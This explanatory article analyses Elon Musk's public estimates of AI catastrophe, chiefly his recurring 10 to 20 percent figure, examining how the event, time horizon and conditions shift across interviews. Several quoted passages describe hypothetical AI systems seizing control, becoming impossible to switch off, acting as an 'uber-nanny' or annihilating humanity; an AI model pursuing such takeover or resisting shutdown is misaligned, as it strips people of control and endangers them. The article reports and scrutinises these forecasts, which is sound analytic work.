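# Elon Musk's 10 to 20 percent estimates of AI catastrophe

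## Musk's AI warnings before the 10 to 20 percent figure

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, has warned for more than a decade that artificial intelligence (AI) could do great harm to humanity. Since March 2024 he has usually put the chance at 10 to 20 percent. That figure has barely changed, but he has described the outcome differently. In March 2024 it was the chance that AI would end humanity. At an investment summit in Riyadh that October, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in Fortune, Musk gave 10 to 20 percent as the chance "that it goes bad". In a 2025 conversation transcribed by PolitiQuote, an online index of public statements, he called the future "80%, maybe 90% likely to be awesome" and described the remainder as a "situation like Terminator", after the film in which machines make war on people. A future can go bad in many ways that leave most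 people alive, and people might win a war against machines.

Musk has both criticized AI and helped develop it. He co-founded OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, in 2015 and left its board in 2018. In July 2023 he launched a competitor, xAI, which makes the Grok models.

People who discuss AI risk call an estimate like Musk's a p(doom), an informal term for one person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe, usually human extinction. Speakers often don't specify the catastrophe or the period, so two people may both say 15 percent despite very different views of the technology, or give figures as far apart as 5 and 50 percent despite similar ones.

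People can check a probability, or compare it with another, only if the event is defined precisely enough for observers to agree later on whether it happened. "AI kills at least nine in ten people" is precise enough, but "it goes bad" is not, because some people would tolerate a future that others consider bad.

A probability estimate also needs a time horizon. If AI carried a constant 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe each year, for example, the chance of catastrophe would be about 5 percent within ten years, 18 percent within forty, and 39 percent within a century. Conversely, a 15 percent chance over five years means a risk of about 3 percent a year, while 15 percent over a century means less than 0.2 percent a year. A government would respond to those two situations very differently.

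An estimate also depends on what the speaker takes for granted. A person might mean the chance of disaster given that somebody builds superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability at almost every intellectual task. If that person puts the chance of disaster at 20 percent if superintelligence is built and zero if it is not, and thinks it only 50 percent likely to be built, the overall chance is 10 percent. An unstated condition could therefore account for the whole difference between the 10 and 20 percent in Musk's range.

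Musk's figures, including the first one on record, from 2017, are offhand percentages, given in conversation with no stated method, event or time horizon. A formal estimate gives the probability of a defined event within a stated period, using a method that others can inspect. Formal estimates are not necessarily more accurate. A weather service can test its 20 percent forecasts by counting how often rain followed them, but AI could end humanity only once, so forecasts of that event can't be tested the same way. Still, readers can see what a formal estimate claims and where its reasoning might fail.

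### The demon and the documentary

Musk's best-known early warning came in 2014, when he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that with artificial intelligence "we are summoning the demon". In a remark that year that attracted less attention, he gave a timeframe, saying the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" lay "in the five year timeframe", or "Ten years at most". The quotation comes from a copy on cur.at of The Next Web's *Elon Musk basically confirms AI is coming to eradicate the human race* (2017).

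Unlike most of his later percentages, that warning had a time limit, which ran out in 2024 at the latest. But Musk gave no probability and did not say what would count as seriously dangerous, so the date's passing shows little about whether he was right. The prediction failed if he meant extinction, but it arguably came true if he meant convincing fake videos or automated fraud.

In 2017, by contrast, Musk gave a percentage but no date. He told the staff of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, "Maybe there's a five to 10 percent chance of success [of making AI safe]", according to the Independent, which drew on a Rolling Stone report. The Independent said he had just shown the staff a documentary about AI and was worried that a handful of large companies would end up controlling systems of "extreme" power. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk warns there’s only a small chance* (2017) listed the companies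 as Facebook, Google, Amazon and "arguably" Apple.

The newspaper added the words in square brackets to explain Musk's remark. The explanation is a fair reading in context, and SiliconANGLE and The Next Web also took him to be speaking about efforts to make AI safe. But it is unclear what would count as success in such an effort, and even less clear what would count as failure. The remaining 90 to 95 percent covers every outcome in which the effort falls short. These outcomes include everyone dying, a few companies holding unhealthy power over everyone else (the worry Musk had just been describing), and unsafe systems causing serious accidents that people survive and recover from.

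Two headlines treated the failure to make AI safe as equivalent to universal death. SiliconANGLE reported "only a small chance artificial intelligence won't kill us all", and The Next Web described AI as coming to eradicate the human race. Musk may well have believed something close to that in 2017, but his quoted sentence does not commit him to it. It also opens with "Maybe", and nearly all his later figures carry similar hedges. He was talking to his own employees, at a company whose products he presented as "safe brain-machine interfaces", so the remark served to motivate them as well as to make a prediction.

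### Not trivial, not zero: April to September 2023

By the spring of 2023, ChatGPT had brought AI into general news, and reporters began asking Musk about it regularly. His answers that year were much milder than his 2017 remark, and he gave no number until November.

Musk gave the first prominent warning in an interview with Tucker Carlson, then a host on Fox News. The Associated Press's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023) dates the recording to 13 April, a few weeks after Musk had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Fox broadcast it in two parts on 17 and 18 April. Musk called AI more dangerous than badly managed aircraft design or bad car production because "it has the potential of civilizational destruction", according to Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*. He qualified this mid-sentence with "however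 small one may regard that probability, but it is not trivial". Duffy and Maruf's CNN report, *Elon Musk warns AI could cause ‘civilization destruction’*, quotes him as saying "non-trivial" and "civilization destruction", which differs slightly in wording but not in substance.

Musk allowed that listeners might regard the probability as small, but by calling it "not trivial" he implied that it was large enough to deserve attention, which is a stronger claim than "not zero". He gave no percentage there, or in a second exchange from the same interview that drew its own headlines. Carlson asked whether it was "conceivable" for an AI to seize power, make people's decisions for them and become impossible to switch off. Musk replied "Yeah, absolutely", according to *Elon Musk Tells Tucker Carlson AI Could 'Absolutely' Take Control of Civilization* (Hutchison, 2023). Because Carlson asked only whether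 a takeover was conceivable, the answer doesn't show how likely Musk thought it was.

In mid-May, David Faber of CNBC asked Musk about AI, "what percentage do you give the chance that it will destroy humanity?", as transcribed in InvestorPlace's *What Does Elon Musk Really Think About AI?* Musk did not give a number. He said people call the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as a human in all areas) a singularity "because it is so hard to predict what will happen after that". He called AI a double-edged sword, with a "strong probability that it will make life much better" and "some chance that it goes wrong and destroys humanity". The Hill quoted the same words and his next sentence, "Hopefully, that chance is small, but it's not zero."

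The most informative exchange of the spring was with Faber, who defined the event as the destruction of humanity and asked for a percentage, leaving only the time horizon open. Musk declined to give one on the grounds that nobody can see past the arrival of such systems. If so, nobody can say whether the chance of destruction afterwards is 2 percent or 40. This is a respectable reason, but it counts equally against the percentages he gave from 2024 onward. A defender could correctly reply that probabilities are meant to express uncertainty, and that a person who cannot foresee an outcome may still have grounds for thinking it unlikely, but the same was true when Musk declined to give Faber a number.

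About a week later Musk spoke by video to the Wall Street Journal's CEO Council Summit. "There's a non-zero chance of it going Terminator," he said, according to Fortune (2023). "It's a small likelihood of annihilating humanity, but it's not zero." In later interviews he gave a percentage for annihilation, his word for AI killing all or nearly all people. Business Insider, which names the Journal's Thorold Barker as the interviewer, reported that Musk also raised a second possibility, that AI might take control for "the safety of all the humans" and become a sort of "uber-nanny". People would survive but lose control of their own affairs. So by May 2023 Musk was already grouping together outcomes with very different death tolls, and he applied "small likelihood" only to annihilation.

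On 13 September Musk attended a closed meeting on AI at the US Capitol with more than sixty senators and several technology company heads, including Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The remarks on risk that made the news came afterwards, when he answered reporters outside. Mediaite's *‘Is AI Going To Kill Us All?!’* describes Hillary Vaughn of Fox shouting that question at him as he left. He said "I hope not", and added that people should think of the future "as a series of probabilities as opposed to certainties". He then said, in the line that most outlets used, "There's some chance—above zero—that AI will kill us all" (Fortune, 2023). SiliconANGLE's *Musk says AI could ‘kill us all’* (2023) included what he said next, "I think the chance is low", followed by an appeal to consider "the fragility of human civilization".

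Musk also described the danger more broadly that day. "The question is really one of civilizational risk," he said, in a quotation credited to NBC News that survives in an RT article on the archive site News Sniffer. He went on to call AI "potentially risky for all humans everywhere". Civilizational risk is a danger to organised human society as a whole, which is broader than extinction because a society can collapse and leave many survivors. Musk spoke of both civilizational risk and extinction in one short exchange with reporters, and his only measures of either were "above zero" and "low".

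Advising people to think in probabilities without giving any is a little odd. "Above zero" excludes only impossibility, since one in a billion and 99 percent are both above zero. "Small" and "low" rule out high probabilities, but people use those words for anything from a tenth of a percent to perhaps 25 percent, depending on what is at stake. For example, a passenger would not call a 5 percent chance of a plane crash low.

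Musk's argument for regulation rested on this wording. He had told CNBC that because the chance was not zero, people should take "whatever actions we can think of" to minimise it. On this reasoning, losing humanity would be so great a loss that even a slight chance of it justifies a great deal of effort. But many other things, including engineered diseases and nuclear war, also have an above-zero chance of ending civilization, and strong measures against one take money and attention from the others. Anyone deciding how much effort to put into AI safety therefore has to know roughly how large the chance is. Musk's comparison with aircraft and cars was a better argument, since governments already regulate both for much smaller harms. But it too assumes that the risk from AI is large enough to justify such rules, and in those months he asserted this without estimating the risk.

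### Rogan, Sunak and an unrequested 20 percent

On 31 October 2023 the podcaster Joe Rogan released a conversation with Musk, recorded shortly before Musk flew to Britain for a government summit on AI safety. In it, Musk described how an AI catastrophe might happen. He said some environmentalists are "extinctionists" who "view humanity as a plague on the surface of the ...", as The Independent's *Elon Musk* quotes him, and he named Les Knight, the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement. If such people programmed an AI, its utility function (the quantity it acts to increase) would be "the extinction of humanity", in the wording of BreakingNews.ie's *Elon Musk*. He thought an AI could also absorb the view that people are a blight without anyone having written it in, and he called this the "biggest danger" that AI poses.

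When Rogan asked about the pause letter, Musk replied that he had signed something "that someone else wrote" and had not expected anyone to pause. He added that making a digital superintelligence "seems like it could be dangerous". He gave no percentage in any of these remarks, but he stated a condition more clearly than in anything else he said that year, because the extinction he described follows from a particular kind of training. Chinook Observer's *Elon Musk reveals his greatest fear about artificial intelligence* (2023) places him at the summit at Bletchley Park the following day.

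The summit ended on 2 November with a public conversation between Musk and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, at Lancaster House in London. Sunak asked what governments should do about the potential risks. Musk compared a regulator to a referee in a sports match, said that AI would most likely be a force for good, and added that "the probability of it going bad is not zero percent". Korn quoted that line in CNN's *Elon Musk sees an AI future where ‘no job is needed’*, and it also appears in the lightly edited transcript in Skeptic's *Are Governments Prepared to Keep AI Safe?* Musk had used the same formula in May and September, but about the death of humanity rather than AI "going bad".

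If the conversation had ended there, Musk would have warned in all his main statements of 2023 that something terrible was possible, but only in broad terms and without giving a probability. The Skeptic transcript leaves out the audience's questions. Metacast's *Latest* (2026), a podcast episode from April 2026 that presents the 2023 conversation as a new interview, has a fuller machine transcript, which turns "magic genie" into "magic gene". In its closing minutes Musk says that the future is "eighty percent likely to be good and twenty percent bad". The mislabelled date and garbled words would make this weak evidence by itself, but Business Insider's *Elon Musk says there's a 'not zero' chance* (2023), published the day after the event, reported the same split.

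Musk gave the 80 and 20 percent figures offhand, without being asked for a probability. The last question, from an Adobe employee, was about digitally signing photographs and video so that viewers could tell real images from fakes. Sunak talked about the elections due in 2024, and Musk joked about a fake picture of the pope in a puffer jacket, then gave the figures as he looked for a cheerful way to finish. Less than an hour earlier he had said "not zero", and in May he had refused a direct request for a percentage.

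It is hard to establish what the 20 percent refers to. "Likely to be good" suggests a chance that the future as a whole turns out badly, and Business Insider's summary gave it that meaning, as "a 20% chance the tech could go bad". The body of the same article describes AI as "likely to be 80% good and 20% bad", which could as easily mean one future with both benefits and harms. The rest of the conversation supports either reading. Musk had spoken of AI that can do every job and leaves people wondering where to find meaning, of bots overrunning social media, and of humanoid robots that one day "get a software update and they're not so friendly anymore". Only the robots resemble the disasters in his earlier warnings, and even for those his remedy was a local off switch.

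It is also unclear whether the 20 percent assumes that people take care or is the risk if nobody does. Musk went on to say that if people are "cognizant and careful about the bad part", the future will on balance be the one they want. Sunak called this "a great note to end on" and closed the event without asking Musk to clarify.

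## March 2024: Musk adopts Geoffrey Hinton's figure at the Abundance Summit

Four months after the Sunak conversation, Musk gave the estimate he would repeat through 2024 and 2025. On 19 March 2024 he spoke by video call from his jet to the Abundance Summit in Los Angeles, an annual event where executives pay to hear about new technology. His host was Peter Diamandis, founder of the XPRIZE Foundation, a nonprofit that runs science competitions, some of them funded by Musk. The theme that year was "The Great AI Debate", and Diamandis had booked speakers from both sides. The organiser's list of recordings, Singularity University's *2024 Abundance Summit* (2024), includes one session titled "Why Care & Caution are Critical" and another, "The Argument for Techno-Optimism". The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton appeared in conversation with the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

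Diamandis asked Musk whether digital superintelligence was humanity's greatest hope or its greatest fear. Musk first said that it is hard to predict what follows superintelligence, as he had told David Faber in 2023, but this time he gave a percentage. He said there was some chance that it would end humanity, and "I probably agree with Geoff Hinton that it's about 10% or 20%", then added "or something like that". He also said that the positive scenario outweighed the negative one, that economic output had no real limit, and that a future of abundance was the most likely result.

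Musk was as optimistic at the summit as he had been with Faber, though Benzinga (2024), a financial news site that covered the talk in its Spanish edition, presented his optimism as a surprising change from his warnings of the year before. But his description of the danger had become more alarming. In 2023 he called the likelihood of annihilation "small", and now he put it as high as one in five. He may have grown more worried, or he may have thought of 20 percent as small all along.

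### What Hinton had said by then

Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, did much of the early work on the neural networks behind modern AI, and in 2023 he left Google to speak more freely about its risks. In March of that year, a CBS interviewer asked him for the chance of AI "just wiping out humanity", the event Musk described at the summit. In the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, he laughed, put it between "naught percent and 100 percent", and added only that it was "not inconceivable". In May, he told Reuters that he was in the camp that considers AI an existential risk, but again gave no number (Fortune, 2023). He did give numbers in a New Year interview at the end of 2023, The Asia Business Daily's *There Is a 50% Chance That AI Surpassing Humans Will Seize Control*. He saw a 50 percent chance that AI would surpass human intelligence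 within 5 to 20 years and, if it did, a 50 percent chance that it would take control from people. The Irish Examiner's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* mentions an earlier, undated Hinton estimate of 10 percent for a "catastrophic outcome". None of these statements gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI ends humanity. The two with numbers describe different events, AI taking control and a "catastrophic outcome", and the only time limit, in the New Year interview, applies just to the arrival of superhuman AI.

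*Ray Kurzweil & Geoff Hinton Debate the Future of AI* (2024), an outside summary of the recording of Hinton's own session at the summit, reports that he gave even odds of superintelligence in 5 to 20 years. It includes no figure for extinction, though it may have left one out.

The New Year interview comes closest to supporting Musk's range. Multiplying Hinton's two 50 percent estimates gives a 25 percent chance that AI both surpasses people and takes control. People might survive under machines that run everything, so reaching a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction requires assuming a 40 to 80 percent chance that a takeover would kill everyone. Hinton did not make that assumption in the interview.

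Hinton later used the range himself. In June 2024 he said he was slightly depressive by temperament and thought nobody had a clue, so he would have said 50 percent. Because other people believed they did have some clue, he moderated the figure to 10 to 20 percent. When a BBC radio interviewer asked that December whether his view of an AI apocalypse had changed, he replied "Not really, 10% to 20%", as NDTV reported. By then the estimate was specifically for human extinction within thirty years. His "Not really" suggests he had held the view for a while, so Musk may well have quoted him accurately in March, from a talk that attracted little notice or from a private conversation.

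Musk took the number from Hinton and gave no reasoning of his own for it. Deferring to someone who knows more about neural networks is fine, but that knowledge doesn't include a record of past extinctions from which to calculate the odds. Hinton's June explanation also shows that he had moved his own estimate a long way towards other people's opinions. Anyone who lists Musk and Hinton as two separate experts who arrived at 10 to 20 percent is counting one estimate twice. Musk may have borrowed less than it sounded, though. At Lancaster House in November, he had put the chance of a "bad" future at 20 percent without mentioning Hinton. In March he took the lower end of the range from Hinton, along with the backing of a famous scientist.

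Musk and Hinton may also have meant different things by the same number, because Musk was talking about what happens once superintelligence exists, and the two men expected it at very different times. Moonshots released the call as a podcast on 25 March, titled *Elon Musk on AGI Safety, Superintelligence, and Neuralink (2024)* (2024). An outside summary with the same title, *Elon Musk on AGI Safety, Superintelligence, and Neuralink (2024)* (2024), gives Musk's timetable. He gave even odds that AI would be better than any individual human by the end of 2025, and expected it to exceed all human intelligence combined by 2029 or 2030. He based this on the computing power devoted to AI, which he said was growing tenfold every six months.

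If the 10 to 20 percent applies only once superintelligence arrives, Musk's timetable leaves the overall risk near that figure and puts most of it in the next few years. Hinton's even odds of superintelligence arriving over as much as twenty years would make the overall risk for that period only 5 to 10 percent. Musk mentioned the risk about a minute into the recording and the dates about four minutes later, and he did not connect them. His timetable also deserves some suspicion because, according to the summary, he has been promising self-driving Teslas "next year" since 2016.

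### From the recording to the write-up

Diamandis published his own account of the talk in April 2024. He wrote "agree" where Musk had said "probably agree", and he described the event with a 10 to 20 percent chance as a "dystopian future".

Musk hedged nearly every part of his spoken answer, saying "some chance", "probably", "about" and "or something like that". He also said "10% or 20%", which sounds like a choice between two round numbers, while the written form "10-20%" looks like a calculated range. Benzinga's Spanish translation kept all four hedges, including "o algo así" for "or something like that", but most English retellings drop some of them. *Elon Musk on AGI Safety, Superintelligence, and Neuralink (2024)* says Musk put "catastrophic AI risk" at 10 to 20 percent and agreed with Hinton. Further down the page, it calls the same number an "extinction risk" and criticizes Musk for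 stating it "casually".

People who write up speech take out fillers, and "probably" looks like one, but here it affects the meaning. "I probably agree" suggests that Musk has a rough idea of what Hinton thinks and no strong objection to it, while "I agree" suggests that he has considered an estimate and endorsed it.

The first change makes Musk's agreement sound firmer, but the second weakens the claim he agrees to. Musk named the end of humanity, while the write-up attaches his number to a "dystopian future," which people could survive. The number can't be exact for both unless every dystopian future ends in extinction. Someone who gives 15 percent to the end of humanity, and thinks people might also survive into a miserable future, must give more than 15 percent to the two together.

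Someone who read only the write-up could not have noticed either change. The recording was public, but it is 32 minutes long, and most people who repeat a figure do not listen to the original. Business Insider also covered the talk and included a response from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thought Musk's figure was far too low.

### Does the positive scenario outweigh the negative?

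On 28 March Diamandis shared a clip of the answer on X. Musk replied that there was a range of outcomes "from terrible to great", but that "the latter is more likely imo".

The post is vaguer than the talk. It gives no number, and it allows for outcomes between terrible and great. The talk had only two scenarios, the end of humanity and abundance, so a 20 percent chance of the first left 80 percent for the second. The post is compatible with those odds, but also with a 25 percent chance of a great outcome, a 15 percent chance of a terrible one, and a 60 percent chance of something in between. A 20 percent risk of extinction means an 80 percent chance that humanity survives, which is a much weaker claim than an 80 percent chance of abundance.

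The post helps explain Musk's statement in the talk that the positive scenario "outweighs" the negative. It suggests he may have meant that the good future is more probable, as does his remark at the summit that abundance was the most likely result. If so, the claim adds almost nothing to his estimate, because anyone who puts the chance of disaster at 10 or 20 percent already thinks it probably won't happen. The claim also doesn't show that building the technology is wise.

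He could also have meant that the good future is worth more than the bad one costs, once both are weighted by their chances. This is a much stronger claim and can be checked with simple arithmetic. Call the chance of disaster p, the gain from a good outcome G and the loss from a bad one L, with both measured against a world that never builds superintelligence. The gamble pays on average if

(1 − p) × G > p × L, which is the same as L ÷ G < (1 − p) ÷ p.

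At 80/20 the right-hand side is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, so the gamble has positive expected value only if the loss is less than 4 times the gain. At 90/10 the loss must be less than 9 times the gain. Lowering the risk from 20% to 10% therefore more than doubles the loss at which the gamble breaks even, but Musk did not choose between the two figures and added "or something like that".

Extinction makes it hard to put numbers in the ratio. One way is to value the world as it would continue without superintelligence at 100 and extinction at zero. At 80/20, the good future then has to be worth more than 125 for the bet to be worth taking (0.8 × 125 = 100). At 90/10, it has to be worth a little over 111. Musk imagines a future with almost unlimited goods. He recommended Iain Banks's Culture novels as the best picture of people living alongside superintelligent machines, and he talked about brain implants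 that might one day store a person's mind, allowing a kind of digital immortality. If any of that is right, 125 seems an easy threshold to meet.

One objection is that there may be a limit to how good life can get. Most people who live comfortably would not accept a one in five chance of death for any amount of money, because extra wealth adds less and less to their lives while death takes everything. If the same is true of humanity as a whole, and the best possible future is worth, say, 110 on this scale, the bet fails at both of Musk's figures (0.8 × 110 is 88, and 0.9 × 110 is 99). People who think the future could be many times better than the present will reject the idea of such a limit. A dying person who might be cured has good reason to reject it too, so the answer partly depends on whose lives are considered.

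Extinction would kill everyone now alive and also prevent all later lives, possibly an enormous number. Some philosophers count those missing lives as part of the loss, while others hold that people who never exist lose nothing. Counting them doesn't necessarily tip the balance against building AI, because a good future would benefit the same later generations, so the possible harm and the possible benefit both grow. Counting them tips the balance only for people who think the end of humanity is worse than the sum of the lives it removes, or that no benefit to some people can make up for it. The strictest of them accept no ratio of benefit to risk and would reject a 1 percent risk as well as a 20 percent one, a position that, applied consistently, also rules out many things besides AI.

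The calculation also leaves out delay. Musk compares building superintelligence with never building it, but most people who worry about the risk want it built later and more carefully. Building it now could be better than never building it and still be much worse than building it a few years later. Suppose the good future is worth 200 on the same scale. Going ahead at a 20 percent risk is worth 160 on average. Waiting until the risk has fallen to 10 percent is worth 180, minus whatever is lost by waiting, so waiting is better unless that loss is more than 20.

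Hinton told Reuters in 2023 that a pause in AI development was "utterly unrealistic", and he told CNN that China would carry on if the United States stopped, according to Fortune. In May 2023 he thought the possible benefits justified continuing, provided that people put comparable resources into making AI safe. When Musk borrowed Hinton's number ten months later, he proposed one safeguard, which was to train AI to be as truthful as possible and never force it to lie. He also gives this idea as a reason for xAI. He did not say how much it would lower the 10 or 20 percent, or whether the figure already assumed that somebody would do it.

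## 2024 and 2025: the same figure for different outcomes

Between the Abundance Summit and the end of 2025, Musk gave a percentage for an AI disaster at least five more times. His figure was always in the 10 to 20 percent range, but the disaster varied. In one of the five cases, his host, rather than Musk, specified the disaster.

### All-In and Riyadh

In 2024, on All-In, a podcast hosted by four technology investors, Musk gave an 80 percent chance of prosperity and a 20 percent chance of human annihilation. The 20 percent is the top of the range he had taken from Hinton in March, and it refers to the same event, the end of humanity. The 80 percent was a new claim, and it left no room for any other outcome. At the summit he had called abundance the most likely result, which could be true of an outcome with a 50 percent chance.

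Taken literally, the split leaves no chance of anything in between, such as a future in which AI makes a few people very rich and most people worse off, or ruins several countries and spares the rest. Musk probably didn't mean to rule such futures out, since people who use round splits tend to have the extremes in mind and don't much care which side the middle cases belong on. But if the 20 percent includes some middle cases, it is not purely an estimate of annihilation.

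In late October 2024, Musk told the Future Investment Initiative, a yearly conference for investors in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, that AI was "most likely going to be great" and put the chance "that it goes bad" at 10 to 20 percent. The two published versions of his estimate differ slightly. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes him as saying "There's this sub chance, that could be 10% to 20%", while Reilly's March 2025 Spectator column, *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us*, has "There's some chance, which could be 10 to 20 per cent". Reilly's version is probably correct, since "sub chance" is not a usual phrase.

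Both versions include "could be", which makes this the weakest of Musk's statements in these two years. The wording tells the audience only that a chance of 10 to 20 percent wouldn't surprise him, not that this is his estimate, and he could have said it while privately believing 5 percent. He ended by saying that the chance was not zero, which was all he had been willing to say for most of 2023.

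The event was also vaguer than before, since people could survive a future that "goes bad". Elsewhere in the talk, Musk called AI "a significant existential threat", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. People who study AI risk use "existential" for extinction and for disasters from which humanity could never recover, but in everyday speech it often just means "very serious". Musk did not connect the two remarks, though a listener who did would have arrived at something close to the Abundance Summit statement.

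He gave dates for nearly everything else. He expected AI to do anything a person can do within a year or two, and to match all people combined "probably three years from that point", or late 2028 to late 2029. He said humanoid robots would outnumber people by 2040, with at least ten billion of them. Reilly also quotes him as saying that AI was getting ten times better each year, so that in four years it would be 10,000 times better, "Maybe 100,000". The multiplication is correct for 10,000, but Musk did not say what would improve by that much, and a system that already answers half the questions on a test can at most double its score.

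Musk gave no date for the danger. If it comes from AI smarter than all humans combined, his timetable puts little of the risk before 2028, but it doesn't show whether the 10 to 20 percent covers the following five years or a much longer period. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Musk has also called himself "pathologically optimistic". If the same optimism affects his view of AI, his dates are too early and his 80 to 90 percent for a good outcome is too high.

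### Rogan, February 2025

Musk gave no percentage on Joe Rogan's podcast in October 2023, but when he returned in February 2025, he spoke of "only a 20% chance of annihilation". He was again estimating the chance of annihilation, as he had on All-In, and again gave a single number instead of a range.

The word "only" shows that Musk was comparing the 20 percent figure with his pessimistic remark to the Neuralink staff in 2017. A 20 percent chance of disaster is excellent news by that standard but appalling by most others. One round of Russian roulette, with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, carries a 17 percent chance of death, which is within Musk's range.

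Reilly quotes Musk as telling Rogan that he had always thought AI would be "way smarter than humans and an existential risk", and that this was "turning out to be true". Musk expected AI to be smarter than the smartest human "by next year, or a couple of years", and smarter than all humans combined "around 2029 or 2030".

The first of those dates had slipped. At the Abundance Summit, Musk gave even odds that AI would be better than any individual human by the end of 2025. Eleven months later, he expected this in 2026 or 2027. The later date, 2029 or 2030, had not changed, and neither had the top of his range for the risk. If he had been estimating the chance of annihilation by, say, 2030, the delay should have lowered it a little, because there would be less time for things to go wrong. But he gave no time limit, so the delay has no bearing on the figure, and listeners can't tell whether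 he reconsidered it or repeated it.

### The Cruz interview, March 2025

Musk's most specific estimate came a few weeks later. Ted Cruz, the Republican senator from Texas, and his co-host Ben Ferguson interviewed him at the White House for Cruz's podcast, Verdict, about fifty days into Donald Trump's second term. Cruz introduced Musk as "my friend". Musk was then heading the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting project, and most of the conversation was about federal spending. The title on the podcast's episode page lists the topics as "DOGE, AI, Trump, Mars & Killer Robots". The Singju Post (2025), which publishes transcripts, dates the premiere to 17 March.

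Cruz began the part on AI by asking how it would change an ordinary person's life in ten years. Musk said that by then it would probably be smarter than the smartest human, and that there would ultimately be billions of humanoid robots. On jobs, he said that goods and services would become "close to free" and that the hard part would be finding meaning in life. Cruz then asked, "Is Skynet real?", referring to the AI that turns on its makers in the Terminator films, and "how real is the prospect of killer robots annihilating humanity?"

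Musk's answer took a few seconds, and written versions of it differ. Reilly, writing that week, has "20 per cent likely, maybe 10 per cent". The Singju Post has "Likely, maybe 10%." A second transcript, on Metacast's *Complete Interview-A Sit Down w Elon Musk at the WH* (2025), has much the same words as The Singju Post, with question marks. Reilly's version makes more sense, since few people would call an event likely and then give it one chance in ten. It also fits Musk's next comment, that the glass was "80 to 90% full", which leaves 10 to 20 percent empty. The transcribers, or their software, must have missed the "20" at the start of his reply.

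### Five to ten years, or ten?

Cruz then asked, "On what time frame?", which neither Faber nor Diamandis had asked. The Singju Post gives Musk's reply as "Actually 10 years." Reilly and Creepy Catalog's *Ted Cruz Went on ‘The View’ and Said Elon Musk Told Him* (2026), which recounted the exchange eighteen months later, both give it as "in five to ten years".

Musk almost certainly said "five to ten years". Metacast's transcript has "Fat ten years", which is nonsense but sounds much like "five to ten years" spoken quickly. The other transcript has "Actually", which would be a strange way to begin because nobody had yet suggested a different period for him to correct. A plain "ten years" would have been easy to transcribe, so the extra word before "ten" in both transcripts suggests that Musk said something there that the software couldn't make out.

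The two versions differ less than they seem to, because both end in March 2035 and the "five" changes only the start. If Musk meant that the disaster would come at some point in the next ten years, with the risk spread evenly, 10 to 20 percent is about 1 to 2 percent a year. But "in five to ten years" more naturally means between March 2030 and March 2035, with little or no risk before then. Spread over those five years, the risk is about 2 to 4 percent a year. This reading also fits what he had told Rogan, since March 2030 is roughly when he expected AI to be smarter than all humans combined.

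Musk may instead have meant that killer robots might first become possible in five to ten years, which would leave the 10 to 20 percent with no end date. This would fit Cruz's next question, whether Musk could "see a world where that's possible", to which Musk said "Yeah". The order of the questions counts against this reading, because Cruz had asked about the time frame immediately after hearing the percentage. The answer is still the closest Musk came in these interviews to a forecast that people could check. If the catastrophe hasn't happened by the spring of 2035, that won't prove him wrong, since he put the chance of avoiding it at 80 to 90 percent.

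### Cruz's event, Musk's number

Cruz, not Musk, chose the words "killer robots annihilating humanity", and his question was narrow because it named both a weapon and a result. AI might kill everybody some other way, such as with an engineered disease, and robots might kill a great many people without killing everyone. To estimate the chance of exactly what Cruz described, Musk would have had to take the chance that AI ends humanity and subtract the chance that it does so without robots. Instead he repeated the figure he had been giving for wider events for a year.

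Musk probably heard Cruz's question as "how likely is the bad outcome?" and repeated the number he had ready. A fire officer could do the same. Suppose the officer puts the chance of a fire in a certain building at 15 percent, and a tenant then asks about the chance of a fire that starts in a toaster. If the officer again says 15 percent, they have probably repeated their figure for any fire without estimating toaster fires.

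His other forecasts also fit badly with a literal reading. In Riyadh he had said that robots would outnumber people by 2040, but the period he gave Cruz ends in 2035. Robots would not need a majority to wipe people out, but if Musk had thought specifically about robots, he would probably have mentioned how many there would be.

Reilly's column opens with other possible fates, in which AI keeps people for entertainment, as his children keep a hamster, or puts them in labour camps. People would survive both, so they fall outside Cruz's question, but both would certainly count as AI that "goes bad", the phrase Musk had used in Riyadh. If Cruz had asked about labour camps, Musk might well have said 20 percent, maybe 10, and people would now cite that as his estimate for labour camps.

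Cruz's question about killer robots was close to Musk's own worries, which may be why he answered so readily. He did not object to Cruz's wording, and at Lancaster House in 2023, without prompting from Sunak, he had brought up robots that turn unfriendly after a software update. But it was Cruz who specified the event, and later accounts have tended to leave that out. In a 2026 interview transcribed by the service Cockatoo, the interviewer reminded Musk that he had given a 10 to 20 percent chance "of killer robots wiping out humanity".

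Musk himself added the other side of the estimate, explaining that the full glass meant "extreme prosperity for all" was "80% likely". The split was the same as on All-In, but the good outcome was stronger because everyone would share in the prosperity.

He had already used the same proportions twice in the interview. When Ferguson asked whether the problems in federal spending came from incompetence or crime, Musk put the ratio of waste to fraud at 80 to 20. He later blamed the government's bad bookkeeping 80 percent on incompetence and 20 percent on malice. He may have had some data for the first ratio, but it is hard to see how anybody could measure the second. Musk seems to say "80/20" when he means "mostly, but with a part that should worry you". That may describe AI well, but it is less precise than a percentage sounds. He also told the hosts his theory that "the most entertaining outcome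 is the most likely", which would make killer robots more likely if he applied it consistently.

Later in the conversation, Musk explained why he wants to build a city on Mars that could survive without supplies from Earth. In Metacast's transcript, he says nuclear war or a meteor strike might end civilization. He doesn't mention AI in that passage, although he had given it a 10 to 20 percent chance of annihilating humanity within ten years. He thought the first person could land on Mars in 2029 at the earliest and the city would take about twenty years. On those dates it would be ready around 2045, ten years after the end of the period he gave Cruz.

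He may have left AI out because Mars would offer little protection from machines cleverer than people, which could travel there too. Or he may have been repeating an argument he had been making long before he gave his AI figures, without updating it. Either way, the estimate seems to have had no effect on the plans he described in the same interview.

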